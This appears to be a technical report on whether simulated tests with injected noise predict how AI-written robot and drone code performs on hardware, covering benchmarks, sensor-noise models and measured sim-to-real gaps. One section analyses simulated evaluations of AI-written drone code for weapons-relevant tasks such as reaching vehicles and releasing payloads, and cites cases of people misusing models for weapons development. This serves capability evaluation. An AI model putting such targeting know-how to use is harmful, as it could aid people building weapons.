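# Do Simulated Tests with Injected Noise Predict How AI-Written Robot Code Performs in the Physical World?

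## What these tests are and what they are asked to predict

Language models can write programs that control robots. Given a request such as "lift the red cube" and a list of the functions in the robot's software, a model writes a Python program that finds the cube in the camera image, works out where to grip it, solves for the joint angles that put the gripper there, closes the fingers, and raises the arm. In this report, "robot code" means a program like this, which turns sensor readings into commands and runs without the model once started.

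*When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of the field by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), describes how language models came to write robot code. In 2022, the models mostly picked the next step from a fixed menu of skills. In 2023, a system called Code as Policies had the model write the whole program instead, and in 2026 general-purpose coding agents, built to repair software, began working inside robot test environments. Ordinary software usually comes with tests that are quick and easy to run after every edit. Robot code lacks such tests, so somebody has to run it on a robot or a stand-in, usually a simulator. Li and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in the simulator also passes on the robot.

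### What a simulator computes

A robot simulator tracks the position and speed of every object and robot joint in an imaginary scene. It repeatedly takes the latest command from the robot code, calculates the forces from motors, gravity, friction and contact, advances the scene by a short time step, and generates the readings that the robot's sensors would give in the new scene. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulated copy of a cheap desktop arm in which the physics advances 240 times a second and the controller acts 30 times a second, so each command spans eight time steps.

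*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as two approximations. Here s is the state of the world, a is the robot's action and z is the sensor reading. The real world has a true law of motion, T_real(next s | s, a), and a true sensor law, O_real(z | s). The simulator replaces them with T_sim and O_sim, which combine physics equations, step-by-step numerical integration and shortcuts that keep the computation fast. For example, most simulators treat the robot's links as perfectly rigid and its motors as responding at once, and few model the battery.

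A simulated test also needs a scoring rule. In Hickok's "next to" task, the object must end up within two inches of its neighbour and stay there for five seconds, which the computer checks from the stored positions. Such rules can have bugs. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulated benchmarks in which one rule counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin.

By default, a simulated distance sensor returns the true distance every time, which is unrealistic. Evaluators therefore inject noise, meaning they add artificial disturbances. If a wall is 2.00 metres away, the simulator adds a small random error to each reading, so the code might receive 2.03, then 1.98, then 2.01. Evaluators can simulate imprecise motors, gusts of wind and lost signals in similar ways. They often also vary starting positions and physical settings such as mass or friction (domain randomisation),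 so that the code cannot depend on one exact value.

Injected noise serves two purposes, which need separate evidence. It stops a program from succeeding by memorising one scene, which can be checked inside the simulator. It is also meant to approximate real-world conditions, which has to be tested on hardware. It may not do this well, because according to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators use bell-curve noise of a fixed size, while real sensor error is often correlated from one moment to the next and changes with motion, temperature and lighting.

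Simulated tests can also introduce errors without using random numbers. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of model-written code for robot arms, compares a setting where the program receives exact object positions with one where it must extract them from rendered images using a real vision model. In the second setting, the errors come from the vision model itself, though the images are still synthetic.

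### Why evaluators work in software

Real trials are slow and expensive. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) calls evaluation one of the biggest bottlenecks in real-robot work, because a statistically meaningful result takes so many trials. Fu and colleagues ran 12 models on seven simulated tasks with 100 trials each, or 8,400 attempts for a single setting of their benchmark. On the real arm, they ran 25 trials per task. Drone-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, tests whether models can write software to fly a small drone around an office. Anthropic's *project pilot* explains that the software version let the evaluators repeat each task many times without setting up a physical flight.

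The code-writing agent in Hickok's benchmark scored 83.2% over 916 simulated episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of 80.7% to 85.7%. On the real arm it succeeded in 29 of 45 episodes, or 64%, which is compatible with a true rate from about 50% to 77%. Running more simulated episodes makes the simulated score more precise, but it doesn't reduce the difference between that score and the real one.

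Simulated tests are also safer, because a mistake in a simulator can't hurt anyone or damage anything. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several models steer a real four-legged robot towards a table. One model, Grok 4.1 Fast, mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it.

A simulator can also give two programs exactly the same random conditions, which is hard to do in a laboratory. Li and colleagues cite work by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which a robot controller succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the lab was reorganised, it failed all 8 trials from the same starting conditions.

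### Three ways for a language model to control a robot

A language model can write code that then controls the robot without the model's involvement. It can also issue each command itself, receiving new sensor readings before every move. Or it can work through a learned policy, a neural network trained to control the robot, either by setting up the training or by supervising a trained policy that proposes the movements.

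Berman and colleagues tried all of these, and the same model could do well in one arrangement and poorly in another. The models were too slow for live control of a legged robot. Balancing one takes roughly 83 commands a second, and the models produced one every two and a half to five seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator between commands, which is impossible with a physical robot. A controller written in advance avoids this delay, and several models wrote Python that balanced a simulated quadruped for nearly two seconds, long enough for the researchers to count it as stable. On kitchen tasks with a simulated arm, the best model succeeded 5.5% of the time when it commanded the movements itself, and far more often when it supervised a learned policy.

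A score therefore measures a model together with its connection to the robot. The surrounding software also affects the score. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of simulated robot tests inside one coding agent, Codex, and 22% of the same tests inside another, Claude Code. Any comparison between simulation and hardware has to use the same model, connection and surrounding software in both.

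This report is about AI-written robot code, as distinct from live control and learned policies. The distinction is not always clear. Hickok's agent, for example, writes programs but also inspects the results as it goes and hands grasping to a learned policy. The report uses evidence about live control and learned policies only where it helps, which is often, because researchers have measured transfer to hardware much more often for learned policies than for written programs. That evidence doesn't necessarily apply to written programs. Fu and colleagues point out that their programs combine perception and motion tools that stay the same in simulation and on the robot, whereas a learned policy may map raw images to motor commands and so depend on how the images look.

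### Four predictions from one score

When a model's code succeeds in, say, 80% of simulated flights, people draw at least four different conclusions from that result, some of which depend much more on the simulator's accuracy than others.

The least demanding prediction is that newer models are getting better at writing robot code. Tests can show this trend despite considerable error, because misjudging a few models out of many barely changes it. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) uses simulation-only tests of drone code mainly to show such a trend and to tell models apart. The company calls the lack of hardware testing a clear limitation.

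A ranking is more vulnerable to differences between simulation and hardware. If model A outperforms model B in simulation but does worse on hardware (a rank reversal), the conclusion that A writes better code is false.

The next kind of claim is that a model has crossed a threshold that matters. Andon Labs' Drone-Bench counts a task as completed once the model's code matches a baseline that its staff wrote with the help of coding agents. If the baseline runs in the same simulator, the result only ranks the model against a fixed reference. Concluding that the model can do the job in a real building is a stronger claim, because it requires the threshold to fall in the same place in the simulator and in the physical world. The result also depends on whether one counts any successful run or the average across runs. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 reached the baseline on four of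 five tasks in at least one of ten runs, but on only three of the five on average.

The hardest conclusion to support is a success rate, such as that the code will work in 80% of real attempts. Anyone who has to budget for failures needs this rate, but a simulated test can provide it only if the simulated rate is accurate or off by a known amount.

These four do not form a strict logical hierarchy, since a simulator could separate adequate programs from hopeless ones but rank the adequate ones wrongly. The distinctions still matter for judging both simulators and models. The metrics in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) cover absolute success rates but give more weight to whether a simulator preserves "decision-relevant conclusions", such as how policies rank.

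In an invented example, program A succeeds in 60% of simulated attempts and program B in 80%, but on hardware A succeeds in 20% and B in 40%. The simulation correctly predicts the ranking, the size of B's lead and, if B comes from a newer model, the trend. But a user who relied on the 80% figure would expect one failure in five attempts and get three. If the threshold for "capable" is 50%, both programs meet it in simulation and neither does on hardware.

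Hickok found a similar result on a physical arm. Five systems, the code-writing agent and four learned policies, attempted the same 45 table layouts in simulation and in reality, and they ranked in the same order both times. Every system scored higher in simulation, but the gap ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points, so no fixed correction would turn the simulated scores into the real ones. The study is small, and Hickok treats the matching order as evidence that simulation ranks these systems correctly, without claiming a precise calibration.

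The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the same code's performance in simulation and on hardware. In the invented example, it is 40 points for each program. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a given real outcome, so one test can have different validity for different outcomes. The invented test has good predictive validity for the ranking but very poor validity for the success rate. The reverse can also happen. If A and B score 70% and 72% in simulation, then 72% and 69% on hardware, the gap is at most three points but the simulated ranking is wrong.

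The sim-to-real gap can also be small when the simulator is inaccurate. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is how far the simulated environment differs from the real one, from the performance gap, which is how far a given controller's results differ between the two. The sim-to-real gap defined above is a performance gap. Code that tolerates the simulator's errors can perform equally well in both environments. So a crude simulator may be a decent test for some programs, and even a very detailed one is not guaranteed to be a good test.

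### Simulations err in both directions

Simulation is often easier than the real task. Hickok's simulated scores exceeded the real ones partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than its simulated copy, and the robot kept knocking it aside. Hickok therefore advises reading simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones.

That advice suits the simulator it came from but fails elsewhere. Fu and colleagues further trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, in simulation, then ran its code both in simulation and on a real robot. In *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that generates simulated scenes automatically, learned policies did far worse in the simulator than on the robot.

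| Study and task | What controlled the robot | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok, tabletop tasks | Code-writing agent with learned grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Hickok, tabletop tasks | Learned policy (GR00T N1.7) | 56% | 24% |
| Fu and colleagues, lifting a cube | Model-written code | 80% | 84% |
| Fu and colleagues, stacking cubes | Model-written code | 44% | 76% |
| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishware | Learned policy (π0) | 34% | 100% |
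| *SimFoundry*, stacking dishware | Learned policy (π0.5) | 64% | 100% |

The cube results come from 100 simulated and 25 real attempts per task. Although 25 is a small sample, chance alone is unlikely to explain the 32-point difference on stacking. The same trained model's code lifted cubes at almost the same rate in both settings, so no single correction to the simulated results would work for every task.

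Simulated scores can also show a clear difference between policies that perform equally well in reality. In the dishware rows, both policies succeeded every time on the real robot, but their simulated scores differed by 30 points. On another *SimFoundry* task, putting away a marker, one policy scored 0% in simulation and 32% on the real robot.

A simulator that is harder than the real world can still rank policies correctly. *DREAM* (2026) tested three learned policies in scenes reconstructed from real workspaces. On both tasks, the policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, although their success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points lower in simulation.

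Simulated scores that are too high are worse for an operator deciding whether to trust a robot near people, while scores that are too low are worse for an evaluator checking that a model is too weak to do harm. The evaluator could mistake the effect of an overly hard simulator for a lack of ability.

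## How software-only tests of AI-written drone code work

In September 2026, Anthropic published three simulated tests of whether language models can write flight software for a small drone. In one test the code has to bring the drone to a vehicle on a road, in another it has to release a payload over a target, and in the third it has to follow a route when satellite positioning (GPS) fails or gives false readings. Anthropic built the tests to track how much AI models could help someone developing weapons.

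### From written brief to score

In each trial, the model receives a written brief and works in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace with a few standard Python libraries but no internet access, library of finished solutions or human help. Partly because of these limits, Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on what models can do. The model writes a flight program and runs it in a simulator with a small quadcopter, wind, sensor noise and a rendered camera view. The quadcopter uses Betaflight, firmware that also runs on real hobby drones, so the evaluators did not have to write their own.

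After each launch, the simulator returns the outcome, the flight path, a log from the motion sensors and frames from the onboard camera. Anthropic chose these to resemble what an engineer would collect from a test flight. The model reads this feedback, edits the code and flies again until it has made 12 launches, or 15 in the payload test. Anthropic ran five to ten trials per setting, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the simulator's random choices).

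The budget limits flights in the official simulator, but models can still test their code outside it. Of the five models, only Claude Opus 5 wrote its own small physics model of the drone and tried its code there before using a launch. So the score partly measures how well a model debugs with few test flights.

### What changes from launch to launch

In the vehicle test, the drone's starting height, distance and bearing change with each launch, as do the vehicle's position, heading and exact speed. The general kind of motion, the vehicle's appearance and the type of surroundings stay the same within a setting. In the navigation test, the timing and form of the GPS interference change slightly between flights, and Anthropic tells the model only that interference may occur. All models fly the same randomised scenarios.

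This is enough to stop a program from memorising one scene. However, the changes Anthropic describes affect the scene and the signals much more than the drone. The company names variation in hardware and latency (delay) among the things that make this kind of engineering hard, but it describes no launch with a heavier drone, a weaker motor or a slower camera.

A controller can be so sensitive to such changes that it scores highly on one machine and fails completely on a slightly different one. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, had coding agents write controllers for 13 kinds of simulated machine, including walking robots and convoys of vehicles, and then altered the machines. Three controllers that made the standard humanoid walk fast kept it upright and moving in at least 94% of runs, but all three failed every run when the researchers made its motors 20% weaker. Agents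 did write controllers that worked with the weaker motors when the task required it. These experiments involved no drones and no hardware.

### Which flights count

The score in the vehicle test is the share of all launches, including the first attempt with untested code, that succeed. It therefore depends on both how soon a model finds a working solution and how reliable that solution is.

Suppose one model's code fails on its first six launches and succeeds on the next six, while a second model writes a program that works half the time and never improves it. Both score 50%, but the first model's final program may work nearly every time. Someone moving to hardware would use only the final program, and the 50% score doesn't measure how often that program succeeds.

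Each launch brings new conditions, so the code never runs twice under the same random draw, but there is no separate final evaluation. Anthropic describes none for the payload test either. Only the navigation test has one. The model gets 12 flights for development, and the evaluators then run its code on five held-out flights, whose conditions the model never saw while writing the code. They record how far the drone is from the destination when the code declares arrival, and how many of the five flights end within five metres.

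Five flights are very few for judging a single program. If a program's true failure rate is p and its flights are independent, it will pass n flights in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Wei and colleagues calculate that a program that passes all five of its test flights could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 40 flights and no failures, that limit falls to about 7%. Their agents could practise on five visible seeds before the grader ran the code on 40 hidden ones. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the pass mark on the visible seeds in their last practice run. Anthropic's repeated trials give 25 to 50 held-out flights per setting, which is enough for a rough average for the model, but each finished program is still tested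 on only five.

### What the scores show

Anthropic tested four of its own models and Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the share of launches that reached the vehicle or, for the payload test, the share of flights whose median miss was under five metres.

| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
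| Vehicle, parked and easy to see | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle, moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Vehicle, all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload, still target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 83% | 92% |
| Payload, target moving at 3 m/s | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | under half |
| Payload, camouflaged target among obstacles | 44% | 53% | 30% | almost none | almost none |
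| Payload, weaving target in gusts | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none | almost none |

Across the vehicle test, Opus 5 succeeded in about 108 of 540 launches and Sonnet 5 in about four, a difference too large to be due to chance. Opus 5's 20% success rate is harder to interpret because it averages nine settings that Anthropic chose and weighted equally. Nearly half of its successes came from the parked vehicle, while every model scored close to zero on the hardest settings. If the test had included only the first two settings in the table, Opus 5 would have scored about 64%. Forecasting a real success rate from the average would require knowing how often each kind of situation occurs in reality.

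Smaller differences are less reliable. Each setting of the vehicle test has 60 launches per model, but they come from only five trials, and launches within a trial share much of the same code. On the parked vehicle, Mythos Preview led Mythos 5 by 70% to 53%, a gap of about two standard errors if all 60 launches were independent. Because they aren't, the real uncertainty is probably larger.

The scoring rule can also change how the models rank. With a stationary target, Sonnet 5 landed more flights within five metres of the target than Kimi K3 did, but Kimi K3 had a smaller median miss (0.4 metres versus 0.5).

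The scores fall sharply in the last row, where the simulator adds gusts of two to six metres per second. Opus 5's success rate drops from 76% to 28%, but the target also weaves in this setting, so the drop can't be attributed to wind alone. Separating the effect of the gusts would take another run with the same weaving target in still air. When Opus 5's code did release a payload, the median miss was 3.9 metres, which is inside the limit, so many of the failed flights probably released nothing.

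The navigation test allows a cleaner comparison because one setting has wind but accurate GPS. In that setting, every model except Sonnet 5 typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When GPS dropped out, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights within five metres, and the two Mythos models typically ended up just under 30 metres away. Kimi K3 ended well over 100 metres away in every setting with interference. Its failures can be attributed to the interference, since its code could fly the route when there was none. Sonnet 5 failed in the same settings, but it couldn't reliably fly the route in wind alone, so its low scores there are weak evidence of how it handles bad GPS.

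When the GPS position drifted slowly away from the true one, all models did poorly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting. Because every success rate there was zero, the rates can't be used to rank the models. They also don't show how close any model is to succeeding, though the miss distances help a little with that.

### Varying the drone, and hiding the disturbances

DroneBench, which the aerospace engineer Josh Holder built in early 2026, varies the drone itself. (Andon Labs' Drone-Bench is a separate project, for which Anthropic reports simulated tasks and a flight on a real drone.) Holder's benchmark has four tasks. In one, a model experiments on an unknown system and has to bring it under control. In another, it estimates a drone's position and velocity from sparse GPS and acceleration readings, including during temporary outages of either sensor. The other two are to write a controller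 that flies a drone from one place to another and to train a neural network that picks a direction of travel from an image. The last task produces a learned policy, so it provides little evidence about written robot code.

The flight controller has to stop the drone within 0.1 metres of each of three targets. For full marks, it must also do so when the drone's mass and the thrust its motors produce for a given command (actuator effectiveness) are each uncertain by 10%. The two errors can compound because acceleration depends on thrust divided by mass. A drone that is 10% too heavy, with motors 10% too weak, accelerates about 18% less than the code expects (0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82). This shortfall lasts the whole flight, whereas random sensor error changes with every reading.

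Holder keeps the exact scoring functions hidden and gives the models only a general account of the requirements, which makes it harder to tune code to the formula. Claude models went from solving about 20% of the benchmark to about 60% in three months. Holder does not treat this as a forecast for hardware. Holder considers the size of the gap to a working real drone still unclear and thinks future versions should include real machines. A 10% margin protects the code only if the real drone falls within it, and checking that requires measuring the drone.

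*RLE-BENCH* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of robotics work, though no drones. Its 51 simulated tasks range from writing code that empties a bin with a robot arm to designing a wheeled base. It tests 11 combinations of a model and its coding software. In each task, the agent can experiment during a development phase, and then a separate program grades the result under hidden conditions. In one group of tasks, agents train a policy that makes a humanoid copy human movements, using a simulation that advances in five-millisecond steps. The grader then uses two-millisecond steps and changes the physics, sensors, terrain and delays, so the policy has to cope with something closer to a different simulator.

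Four of the tasks allow a direct comparison between development scores and final scores. In all four, agents trained policies for robot arms and could check their progress as they worked. When they could practise on the kind of task the grader would use, their development scores were within five points of their final scores. When the grader added disturbances the agents had never seen, final scores were lower than development scores by 19 points on one set of tasks and 41 points on another. Several agents invented disturbances to practise on, but none eliminated this difference.

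Those losses occurred entirely in software. They also show that "held-out" can mean two different things. The held-out flights in Anthropic's navigation test are more like the tasks that agents could rehearse, because they are new draws of a kind of interference that the model already encountered in its 12 development flights. A good result there would show that the code hasn't merely memorised particular flights, but it would be weak evidence of how the code handles disturbances that the simulator never produced, some of which a real drone will face.

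Overall scores in RLE-Bench range from 16.3 for the weakest combination to 73.4 for the strongest. The score combines success rates with measures such as estimation error and speed, so 73.4 does not mean that the robot succeeds 73% of the time. Readers can use the scores to rank combinations or identify trends, but not to forecast a success rate. Ma and colleagues also state that performance in simulation does not establish reliability or safety in the real world.

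### Does separating models show that the scores predict reality?

Anthropic gives two reasons why its simulation-only results are still informative. First, its investigators have already caught people using models for this kind of work, so the company doesn't need the simulations to prove that the threat is real. Second, weaker models fail the tests and stronger ones pass, though in some settings every model fails. From this the company concludes that future progress on the tests will "meaningfully translate to real-world improvements".

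Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four operations that used the company's models to develop software or designs for weapons. One group carried out a live field test, which appears to have failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working device. Another tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The people involved already had relevant expertise and access to hardware.

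These cases show that people want this help and that some of them get as far as physical testing. They don't validate the simulator, because nobody has matched the code from any case with a simulated score. The failed field test isn't evidence for or against the scores, since the software, the hardware or something else might have caused the failure. Anthropic picked the cases for being notable, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed or fail. The company presents them as evidence that the threat exists, not as validation, and uses the simulations to show how fast capability is growing. That use of the simulations works only if capability outside the simulator grows along with capability inside it, and the only support offered for this link is that the tests distinguish between models.

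Separation is certainly necessary. If every model got the same score, the test couldn't predict any difference between them. It isn't sufficient, though. Suppose a model's simulated score is the sum of two parts:

simulated score = A + B

A comes from skills that would also help on a real drone, and B comes from skills that help only in this simulator, such as coping with its simplified graphics. The better model in simulation will usually be the better one on hardware if models differ mostly in A, but it may not be if they differ mostly in B. The spread of scores can be identical in both cases, so we can't use it to tell them apart. In SimFoundry's dishware task, which tested learned policies, the simulated gap between the two policies disappeared on the real robot.

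There is some reason to think B matters in the drone tests. Anthropic notes that its rendered scenes are far simpler than real ones, which makes the visual task easier. But real drones may carry better cameras, and a rendered vehicle can blend into the background more completely than a real one would. Most of the models' scores drop to zero in such low-contrast scenes.

Much of what separates these models looks like ordinary engineering skill. Building a rough physics model to avoid wasting launches would also help with a real drone, perhaps more so, since real crashes cost money. Likewise, a model whose code can't follow a simple route in simulated wind probably won't do better outdoors. Opus 5 and the two Mythos models also beat Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 in almost every setting across three rather different tasks, and it would be surprising if such a wide, consistent gap vanished completely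 on hardware. The results therefore give some support to the broad trend Anthropic wants to show, though more because of the consistency of the gap and the nature of the mistakes than because the tests separate the models at all.

The simulated tests give much less support to a ranking of the best models, because the order changes from one simulated setting to another. Mythos Preview beats Opus 5 by 53% to 44% when the target is camouflaged among obstacles, but scores 4% to Opus 5's 28% when a plain target weaves in gusts. Mythos Preview also leads Mythos 5 in the first setting and trails it slightly in the second. Some of these reversals may be chance. If they are real, the ranking on hardware depends on which simulated setting is most like the real conditions, and only flying the same programs on a real drone could show which one that is.

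## What injected noise represents and what it leaves out

The simulated drone tests add wind, sensor error and GPS faults to imitate the conditions of a real flight. How well this works depends on the kind of error as well as its size, because two errors that look equally large in a single reading can affect a robot very differently. Code can also fail on hardware because of problems that aren't noise.

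### The standard sensor model

Engineers usually describe a sensor reading as a sum:

reading = true value + bias + white noise

White noise is a new random error in each reading, so it partly cancels when the code averages many readings. Bias stays the same or drifts slowly, so averaging doesn't remove it. Project Aria's *IMU Noise Model*, which documents the motion sensors in Meta's research glasses, splits bias into an offset that appears each time the sensor starts up and a slow random drift after that.

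Consider a ground robot that works out its position from an accelerometer alone. Its code adds up the acceleration readings to get speed, then adds up the speeds to get position, 100 times a second for 30 seconds. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, derives how the two errors grow:

position error from bias = b × t² / 2

typical position error from white noise = σ × t^1.5 × √(Δt / 3)

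Here b is the bias, σ is the standard deviation of the white noise (its typical size in one reading), t is the elapsed time and Δt is the time between readings. Suppose b and σ are both 0.05 m/s², about half a percent of gravity. Then after 30 seconds:

bias: 0.05 × 30² / 2 = 22.5 metres

white noise: 0.05 × 30^1.5 × √(0.01 / 3) ≈ 0.47 metres

The bias produces an error 47 times as large as the white noise does. The ratio of the first formula to the second is √(3n) / 2, where n is the number of readings, so it keeps growing as the robot drives. A faster sensor would reduce the error from white noise but not from bias.

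An evaluator can't make up for a missing bias by adding more white noise. Producing a typical error of 22.5 metres would require white noise of about 2.4 m/s² in every reading, roughly a quarter of gravity, which would hide a bump from any code that looks for one in individual readings. It would also favour code that smooths the readings, which reduces white noise but not bias. To correct for bias, the code has to measure it, for example by averaging the readings while the robot stands still, and then subtract it. In a simulator without bias, a program that includes this step does no better than one that omits it, but on hardware the two could end up 20 metres apart.

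Even the calibration step can go wrong, because an accelerometer also senses gravity. Woodman calculates that an error of just 0.05 degrees in the estimated tilt adds a false horizontal acceleration of 0.0086 m/s². By the formula above, this puts the robot almost four metres off after 30 seconds. (Woodman gives 7.7 metres, apparently because the calculation leaves out the division by two.)

Real robots rarely rely on an accelerometer alone, and white noise is sometimes the larger problem. Woodman made 500 recordings of a motionless sensor unit, each 60 seconds long, and computed its position from the readings. The computed position drifted by 153 metres on average. Almost all of the drift was horizontal, because errors in the gyroscopes, which measure rotation, tilted the estimated orientation, so part of gravity was counted as horizontal acceleration. Using simulations, Woodman attributed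 most of the drift to white noise in the gyroscopes. Adding a magnetometer, which works like a compass, cut the average error to about five metres. An evaluator therefore has to know which sensors the code uses and how it combines them before deciding which errors to add.

The standard noise model is an approximation. Project Aria recorded its sensors for 24 hours at a steady temperature but couldn't measure the bias's slow drift with confidence, because real chips of this kind don't follow the model very well. Its engineers start from a measured value and inflate it by a tuning factor. Temperature changes, which the recording avoided, can shift the bias further.

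GPS readings can also be biased. Every model handled slow GPS drift badly in Anthropic's navigation test. This drift is a form of bias, so smoothing the readings would not have helped the code much.

### Delay and lost readings

Readings can also arrive late or not at all. A fuller version of the model is:

reading at time t = true value at time (t − delay) + bias + white noise, or no reading

If a robot moves at 2 metres per second and its position readings arrive 0.15 seconds late, it is 0.3 metres ahead of where the code places it. Filtering out the noise can't correct this error and can increase it. If the code averages the last 31 readings at 100 readings a second, the result describes where the robot was 15 readings ago. That adds another 0.15 seconds of delay and doubles the error to 0.6 metres. So a test with a lot of white noise and no delay encourages heavy smoothing, which may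 be a poor choice on a robot whose sensors are already late.

The effect of lost readings depends on how they are spread over time. If a simulator drops 10% of readings, each independently of the others, the probability of losing 50 in a row is 0.1⁵⁰, which is practically zero. But at 100 readings per second, a radio that cuts out for half a second loses 50 in a row, and a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels a metre in that time. Aljalbout and colleagues add that many real robots respond to a long dropout by slowing to a safe stop. Simulators almost never include this behaviour, so code is rarely tested on reconnecting to a robot that is no longer doing what it last commanded.

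Researchers often combine several kinds of error. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), which trains a drone to fly through a moving opening, shifts the position of each corner of the opening in the camera image by up to 10 pixels in each direction. It also delays the drone's responses by 30 to 40 milliseconds and randomly scales the thrust. The delay is chosen once per flight, so it acts like a bias. The corner errors are independent of one another, so they rarely reproduce the effect of a slightly turned camera, which would move all the corners the same way.

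### Which real problems a simulator can randomise

An evaluator can add bias the same way as this delay, by drawing a random value at the start of each run and keeping it until the end. This also works for a robot's mass, the friction of a floor or the strength of a motor, as in Josh Holder's DroneBench, which varies mass and thrust.

There is good evidence that varying simulated conditions such as mass and delay can prepare a controller for hardware. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a robot that pushed real objects without further training after its developers had varied mass, friction, damping and delay in simulation. It also describes a robot hand that learned to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, with the ranges of variation growing as the policy improved. Both robots used learned policies rather than written code, but the same kind of variation can at least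 expose a written program that works only at one exact mass or delay.

But evaluators can only vary quantities that the simulator contains. *World Models* (2026) makes this point about contact between objects, noting that randomisation changes a physics engine's parameters but not its basic assumptions. If every simulated object is perfectly rigid, no choice of mass or friction will make one bend. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* reports the same limit in work on four-legged robots, where randomising the physics wasn't enough to get controllers working on the real machine. The researchers first had to build a better model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain.

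| Problem on the real robot | Can random settings imitate it? |
|---|---|
| Scatter in sensor readings | Yes, if the size and pattern over time are realistic |
| A heavier load or weaker motor | Yes, if the range includes the real value |
| Gusts of wind | Roughly, since simple wind models leave out much of real turbulence |
| Constant bias or delay | Yes, if the value lasts for the whole run |
| Wrong units or coordinate frame | No, if the simulator uses the same wrong convention as the code |
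| A camera that someone has knocked | Not with image noise; the simulator has to move the camera without telling the code |
| Bending, sticking or slipping objects | No, if the contact model leaves these effects out |
| Wear, heat or a draining battery | Only partly, because a fixed random value doesn't change during the run |
| A situation nobody thought of | No |

Injected noise may not reveal a mismatch in coordinate frames, the sets of axes in which programs express positions and directions. Suppose a simulator reports heading clockwise from north, while the real sensor reports it anticlockwise from east. Code written for the simulator could pass with any amount of compass noise and then turn the wrong way on its first real run. Evaluators can avoid some of these mistakes by running the code through the robot's real software, as Anthropic did with the Betaflight firmware, but this helps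 only with the parts of the system that are the same in simulation and on the real robot.

Contact is harder to simulate accurately. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robot hands, lists effects that most simulators simplify to save computing time, including soft materials that deform, friction that varies, rolling resistance, and contact at several points at once. These effects matter throughout a grasping task, but hardly at all for a drone that touches nothing between take-off and landing. The same simulator could therefore be a fairly good test of flight code and a poor test of code for a robot arm.

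Other problems depend on what the robot has been doing. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a motor's maximum torque depends on battery voltage, which drops when the robot draws a lot of power and varies with the battery's temperature and age. A real robot may therefore be unable to accelerate as sharply as it could in simulation. Simulating a weak motor for a whole run wouldn't show whether the code copes with a motor that weakens halfway through. Manufacturers also build filters and safety limits into motor controllers, often without giving users access to them, so an evaluator may not know what to simulate.

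Sensor errors can also depend on what the robot is looking at. Depth cameras, which measure distance, tend to lose data along the edges where a near object stands in front of a far one. This is a particular problem for code that must find an object's edges to grip it. Random error spread evenly across the image would not reproduce this concentration of errors at the edges.

When a simulator's basic physics is wrong, Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a learned residual model. Researchers record how the real robot moves, compare this with the simulator's predictions, and train a neural network to correct for the difference. One group did this for the aerodynamic forces on a fast-moving quadcopter. The method needs data from the real robot, so evaluators who have only software can't use it.

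Any test, including a physical one, can miss unforeseen situations. Randomising known quantities may still make code more tolerant of surprises, but this isn't guaranteed. Several of the agents Ma and colleagues tested had practised on disturbances of their own, and unfamiliar ones still lowered their scores.

### A measured gap on a real drone

Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, tested the same control system under matched conditions in simulation and on a real drone with eight propellers. The drone had to follow straight lines between waypoints despite the wind. A conventional controller flew it, while a neural network adjusted its target velocity by up to one metre per second in each horizontal direction to counteract the wind. Because this system combines a learned policy with ordinary control software, the size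 of the gap between simulation and reality may not carry over to AI-written code.

The researchers trained the network in random winds with turbulence and added noise to its sensor readings to prepare it for real conditions. They then made five real flights, four along an E-shaped route and one along a longer route with more complex turns. To reproduce the weather in simulation, they estimated the wind from how the real drone drifted when it held its height without controlling its horizontal position. They then flew the same routes in simulation with that wind plus artificial turbulence.

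| Measure | E-shaped route, simulated | E-shaped route, real | Longer route, simulated | Longer route, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the line | 0.49 m | 1.18 m | 0.54 m | 1.29 m |
| Largest distance from the line | 2.00 m | 4.62 m | 2.04 m | 4.99 m |
| Time more than 2 m from the line | 0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | 20.7% |
| Time more than 5 m from the line | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

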